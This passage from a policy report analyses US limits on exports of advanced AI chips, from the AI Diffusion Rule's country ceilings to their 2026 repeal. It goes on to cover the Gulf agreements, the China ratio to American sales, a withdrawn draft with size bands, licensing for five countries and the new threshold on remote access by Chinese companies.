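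- BIS would lower the small-order exemption of 1,700 H100s, which Anthropic valued at about $40 million per order.
- BIS would receive more money for enforcement.

The proposal for agreements would have closed a gap in the rule, because UVEUs could apparently have placed far more than 50,000 chips in a country without an agreement with its government. The proposal on small orders conflicted with the view of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which considered the exemption already outdated. The TPP of some of its members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years. Anthropic suggested that the four agencies that review pre-approved companies should choose a new figure, and did not name one itself.

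Chipmakers had a commercial interest in selling more chips abroad. Rhodium Group noted that Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep their most advanced model weights private, stood to benefit commercially from rules that made it harder for foreign competitors to emerge.

Supporters at research institutes were less committed to the ceilings themselves. In a RAND paper, Heim asked whether export controls could create a US-led AI ecosystem, a goal that depends on other countries choosing to stay in it. After DeepSeek's success, Heim and a RAND colleague argued for "smarter" export controls rather than abandoning them. CNAS had recommended keeping quantity limits for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

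Egan, also at CNAS, thought the rule had the right goals but relied too much on restrictions imposed without consulting partners. She proposed separate agreements with a few important countries, starting with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, Australia and the United Kingdom. For the two Gulf states, she wanted safeguards to keep them from overtaking the United States in computing power. Such agreements could fit each country's needs better than a uniform ceiling of 50,000 H100s, but officials would have to negotiate them one at a time.

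## Other limits on quantity since the caps were dropped

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with regulatory requirements and undermined diplomatic relations. Chipmakers and foreign governments had been making the same complaints since January. None of these reasons depended on the size of the caps, since a cap of 100,000 H100s would have involved just as much paperwork as one of 50,000.

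According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS promised a formal notice of repeal and a replacement rule but did not say when the replacement would come or what it would contain. Szkutak (2025), in *Trump admin officially rescinds Biden’s AI diffusion rules*, cited reporting that the government would probably negotiate with individual countries instead of setting blanket limits. Meanwhile, BIS told its staff not to enforce the diffusion rule.

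### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

BIS could not repeal a regulation with a press release, so the limits stayed in the printed text until November 2026. In January 2026, BIS revised part of section 742.6(b)(10), the paragraph that contained the country ceiling, to change its policy on China, but it left the ceiling unchanged.

This hardly mattered for the ceiling itself, which was an instruction to officials about how to review license applications, so an exporter could not violate it by shipping a chip. But the worldwide license requirement applied directly to exporters. A company that shipped H100s to Poland without a license in 2026 was relying on BIS's promise not to enforce a requirement that was still in the regulations.

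The promise also cast doubt on the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China, because the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten the provisions around it. According to The Jakarta Post (2026), the May 2025 announcement created an "opening" for sales to these companies. BIS tried to close it with guidance issued on 31 May 2026. A BIS spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026) said the guidance only clarified requirements that had existed since 2023. Some Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have bought chips before the guidance came out.

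According to the law firm Baker Botts, BIS scrutinized Malaysia and Thailand more closely after the withdrawal because of a surge in chip shipments and data center investment. The firm also mentioned reports that the administration was drafting new controls.

### The formal repeal

In its press release, BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule of 19 November 2026 and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

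The rule runs to 30 pages and amends ten parts of the export regulations. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, lists what BIS removed:

- the worldwide license requirement
- the Tier 1 exemption and the small-order exemption
- the pre-approval system for data centers, including its limits on quantity
- the list of countries with higher ceilings
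- the controls on model weights.

Gayed calls this one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. That description fits a buyer in Poland, who no longer needs a license. But a university in Indonesia that wants a few dozen H100s appears to be worse off than under the AI Diffusion Rule. It now needs a license, while the rule's small-order exemption would have let it receive up to 1,700 H100s a year after signing a certificate.

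According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule, which covers advanced chips made abroad.

Between the withdrawal and the repeal, the government and Congress tried or considered several other ways of limiting quantities:

| Type of limit | Quantity | Who sets it | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated volumes | A reported 500,000 chips a year for the United Arab Emirates | The two governments, then the Commerce Department through licenses | Large exports without security commitments or investment in the United States |
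| Priority for American buyers | Whatever American customers do not want | Demand in the United States | Chinese buyers getting chips while American buyers wait |
| Ratio to American sales | For each type of chip, half the amount shipped to US customers | BIS sets the percentage, and sales determine the amount | China getting ahead of the United States through imports |
| Size bands | Stricter conditions above 1,000 and 200,000 GB300s | BIS, in a draft it withdrew | Very large clusters without government commitments |
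| Licenses by destination | No published number | BIS, one application at a time | Diversion through five countries |
| Limit on remote access | 12 million TPP per data center | BIS | Chinese companies renting chips they may not buy |

### Volumes negotiated with the Gulf states

The May 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates provided for imports of 500,000 advanced chips a year, as Egan reported. About a fifth were for G42, according to Fortune, and the rest were for American companies building data centers there.

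If all of the chips were GB300s, a year's imports would total 30 billion TPP, or about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. That is 38 times the AI Diffusion Rule's three-year ceiling. G42's share alone would be about 379,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than the 320,000 that a National Validated End User (NVEU) could have accumulated by the end of 2027.

The licenses came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and HUMAIN, the Saudi state-owned company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Each authorization covered up to 2.1 billion TPP, or about 133,000 H100-equivalents. G42's authorization was about a third of the number reported for a single year. The volume in an agreement between governments is therefore a poor guide to what a country has received, since the Commerce Department can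 still decide how much to license and when.

The Emirates also agreed to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. This resembles the 50% limit in the AI Diffusion Rule, under which an American cloud company needed one chip in the United States for every chip abroad. But the cloud company had to own its American chips, while the Emirates could meet their commitment by financing a data center that an American company was going to build anyway, which would add no computing power in the United States.

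Negotiation lets officials set a volume for a particular buyer and ask for something in return, which they could not do under a uniform ceiling. But it is slow, as G42's earlier talks showed, and other buyers cannot look up the limit in a regulation. A company in Kazakhstan that wanted 35,000 GB300s could not tell from G42's license whether it had any chance of getting them.

### Priority for American buyers

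Some members of Congress wanted a limit based on scarcity. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final bill that December.

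A rule that gives American buyers priority sets no fixed limit on exports to China. It would leave no chips for China if American companies had ordered all that Nvidia can make, but would allow unlimited exports if American demand fell. The rule would protect American buyers from delays, but it would not stop China from building up a large stock of chips when supply was plentiful.

Nvidia opposed the bill and said it would solve a problem that did not exist. Whether the problem existed depended on the supply of chips, which Anthropic and critics of the AI Diffusion Rule had also disagreed about. The bill's priority requirement dealt with the order in which a seller filled its orders. It would not have replaced the share limits, because an American cloud company served first could still have put its chips in Malaysia.

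### A ratio to American sales

About a month after Congress dropped the bill, BIS adopted a similar condition for China, along with a limit on quantity. Its January 2026 rule moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory, meets both tests, while the B200 fails the first with a TPP of 36,000.

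The Bureau of Industry and Security set the quantity limit as a ratio, for which the applicant has to supply evidence:

TPP of the chip exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP of the same chip shipped to US customers for use in the United States

The American total covers the period from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the license application. The law firm Pillsbury calls this condition a "Volume Cap". Both sides of the formula refer to the same chip, so the result is the same whether one counts TPP or chips.

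If American customers have received 1,000,000 H200s by the time Nvidia applies, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000, or a third of the combined total for the US, China and Macau. If American customers received another 200,000, the limit for China and Macau would rise by 100,000. If they bought GB300s instead, the limit would not rise, because the GB300 is a different chip. The limit would not fall if American customers discarded their H200s, because BIS counts chips shipped, not chips still in use.

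In this example, China's limit for a single type of chip is ten times the 50,000 H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule had allowed Malaysia under ordinary licenses. Both limits were in the export regulations from January to November 2026, though BIS was enforcing only the one for China. China's position is somewhat weaker than this comparison suggests, because BIS would have presumed approval for Malaysia up to its limit, while an application for China that meets every condition gets only a case-by-case review.

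BIS set no overall limit for China. Each type of chip has its own allowance, equal to half its American sales, so if AMD's MI325X also qualified, exports of it would not count against the H200's allowance. A chip designed only for the Chinese market would have no American sales and therefore no allowance. This gives Nvidia much less reason to redesign its chips for China, as it did after the 2022 controls.

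BIS gave a start and an end date for the American shipments but not for the Chinese ones. The word "aggregate" suggests that it meant all exports of the chip to China, by every seller, since the chip's launch. If BIS counted each application separately, a company could ask for the full 50% several times. Some applicants would also find the count difficult. A server maker that wants to export H200s knows its own sales, but probably only Nvidia knows how many H200s have gone to customers in the United States.

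The other conditions include a version of priority for American buyers:

- Exports must not delay any existing or new American order for any of the applicant's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. This goes beyond the chip being exported, so a shortage of GB300s could block a sale of H200s.
- Production for China must not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
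- An independent laboratory in the United States has to check each shipment before export, though it may test a sample.
- The buyer needs procedures to keep out military users, including those who would connect remotely, and the applicant has to list intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from other countries, so an H200 made in Taiwan would have to pass through the United States to qualify.

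BIS said the conditions were meant partly to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The ratio guarantees this for imports of a given chip, but not for China's total computing capabilities, because it doesn't cover Huawei's chips, smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The United States also has newer chips that China isn't allowed to buy, which probably matters more to its lead than the exact percentage.

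The China ratio is more like the share limits than any other limit since 2025. Both allow more chips abroad when more go to the United States. But the share limits applied to a company's own chips and gave it a reason to build in the United States, while the ratio gives Nvidia a reason to sell more H200s to American customers, perhaps at a lower price, so that it can sell more to China.

### Size bands in the 2026 draft

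In March 2026, Bloomberg and Reuters reported on a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to nearly every country, with conditions that depended on the size of the purchase:

| Size of purchase | Approximate H100-equivalents | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | Up to 3,800 | A simplified review, with some exemptions possible |
| Larger clusters | 3,800 to 758,000 | Clearance before applying for a license, with conditions such as site visits |
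| More than 200,000 GB300s owned by one company in one country | More than 758,000 | Security commitments by the host government and investment in American AI |

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft later that month. While the draft was under discussion, the department said that it was considering how to formalize the approach from its Middle East agreements and that it would not bring back the AI Diffusion Rule.

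The top band looks like the Emirates agreement turned into a general rule. The draft also had more in common with the AI Diffusion Rule than the department's statement suggested, since it would have restored a worldwide license requirement, with lighter treatment for small orders and talks between governments for the largest ones. The main difference was that the bands determined how closely officials would review a purchase, without capping the total a country could receive.

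This would have avoided the race for a shared allowance that Hughes Hubbard had warned about, because one company's purchase would not have reduced what another could buy. For the same reason, the bands would not have limited a country's total. Ten companies with 100,000 GB300s each could have put a million in one country without any of them reaching the top band. Officials could have refused some of the applications, but they would have had no published country limit to cite.

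Buyers could also have split their orders to get the simplified review, for example by dividing 3,000 GB300s among three companies. BIS had dealt with this in the small-order exemption by counting a corporate group's purchases together, and a rule with bands would have needed something similar.

### Licenses for five countries, with no published number

In its November 2026 rule, BIS required a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said presented a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

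BIS reviews these applications case by case, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story. There is therefore no longer a published quantity up to which BIS would presume approval for a Malaysian company. BIS could approve an order for 100,000 H100s or refuse one for 100. However, a competitor can no longer use up the country's allowance before the company applies.

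The license requirement does not apply to chips for companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States, as long as the seller files reports. Gayed says these are monthly and that the first were due on 1 December 2026. For American cloud companies, this reverses the policy behind the share limits, as the example of a 100,000-H100 data center in Malaysia shows:

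| Owner of the data center | Under the AI Diffusion Rule | Under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | Allowed for a UVEU that owned at least 1.43 million H100-equivalents worldwide | No license because of the destination, but monthly reports |
| German cloud company | The same as for the American company | A license, after case-by-case review |
| Malaysian company | Above the country ceiling, so it would have needed NVEU status | A license, after case-by-case review |

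Oracle, which Patel and colleagues had found to be far over the share limits, could now build as much in Malaysia as it liked. Gayed points out that the rule favors American companies over foreign competitors in some of the world's fastest-growing cloud markets. Critics had said the same about the AI Diffusion Rule, although it let large companies from allied countries qualify on similar terms. In these five countries, a German or Japanese company now has to apply for licenses that an American company doesn't need, but neither needs them in Poland or Portugal.

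The exemption makes sense if the goal is to prevent smuggling, since none of the large American cloud companies is accused in the cases that Epoch AI collected. But it does nothing to keep computing power in the United States. BIS could learn from the monthly reports how many chips an American company has received in Malaysia, but not what share of the company's total chips they make up.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited this exemption to the five countries. It also restored the 2023 license requirement for the Gulf states, so an American company building in the Emirates still seems to need a license. BIS appears to want control over chip volumes in the Gulf even when the buyer is American, which fits the government's practice of negotiating those volumes.

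BIS also warned that it would consider import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system for countries whose governments tolerate evasion of the rule, and blacklisting for the companies and people involved. The threat of penalties now gives Malaysia a reason to act against smugglers, but BIS no longer offers it more chips for doing so, as it did under the AI Diffusion Rule.

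With the repeal, the export regulations no longer cap a country's total computing power or require cloud companies to keep a minimum share of their computing power in the United States.

### A limit on what Chinese companies can rent

The November rule adds one new numerical threshold. Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips to an overseas data center if they know it will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China. That is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s, less than half of what the small-order exemption would have let one buyer import in a year.

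Before this rule, renting computing power was largely outside the export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. The alert concludes that the new rule narrows the position but does not entirely overturn it. BIS still controls the supply of the chips, but the license now depends on who will use them remotely.

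The threshold is far below what a company would need to train a leading model. At 40% utilization, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS said it wanted to prevent Chinese companies from running advanced models as well as training them, which helps explain the low threshold.

The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites, 14,000 in total, without any site passing the threshold. It could run copies of a finished model at every site, but it could not easily train one large model across them, because connecting the sites would probably make them linked.

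BIS was less clear about whether to count customers together or separately. In one passage it referred to computing power for "an entity" based in China, and in another to "companies". A data center that rents 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies would be over the threshold if BIS counts them together and far below it if BIS counts them separately. The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on both the threshold and how customers are counted.

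Data centers that were already serving such customers must get a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An operator that later changes how it uses its chips also needs a license. For example, a Malaysian company that imported 5,000 H100s to serve local banks would have to apply before renting them to a Chinese company instead, even though the chips would stay in the same building. BIS also made assertions about whether earlier rentals of this kind were legal. Morrison Foerster calls those assertions significant but contestable.

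The largest gap may be the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance could presumably rent chips in Malaysia to run TikTok's recommender system without the chips counting toward the threshold. The same chips could also train a language model, and the operator would have to know what its customer was running to tell which use it was.

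This limit addresses the problem of Chinese companies using foreign data centers much more directly than the country ceiling or the share limits did. It also applies to American companies, which are exempt from the five-country license requirement but not from the remote-access control. BIS also requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, which would give BIS some of the information that CNAS and ChinaTalk had said was missing.

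The new control does not seem to cover data centers in the United States, because it applies to chips going to overseas sites. If so, ByteDance could respond to a refusal in Malaysia by renting in Virginia. A bill from Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, would extend export controls to remote access more generally. The House has passed it, ABC News reports. Like the November rule, the bill deals with who may use the chips and would not cap the number in any country.
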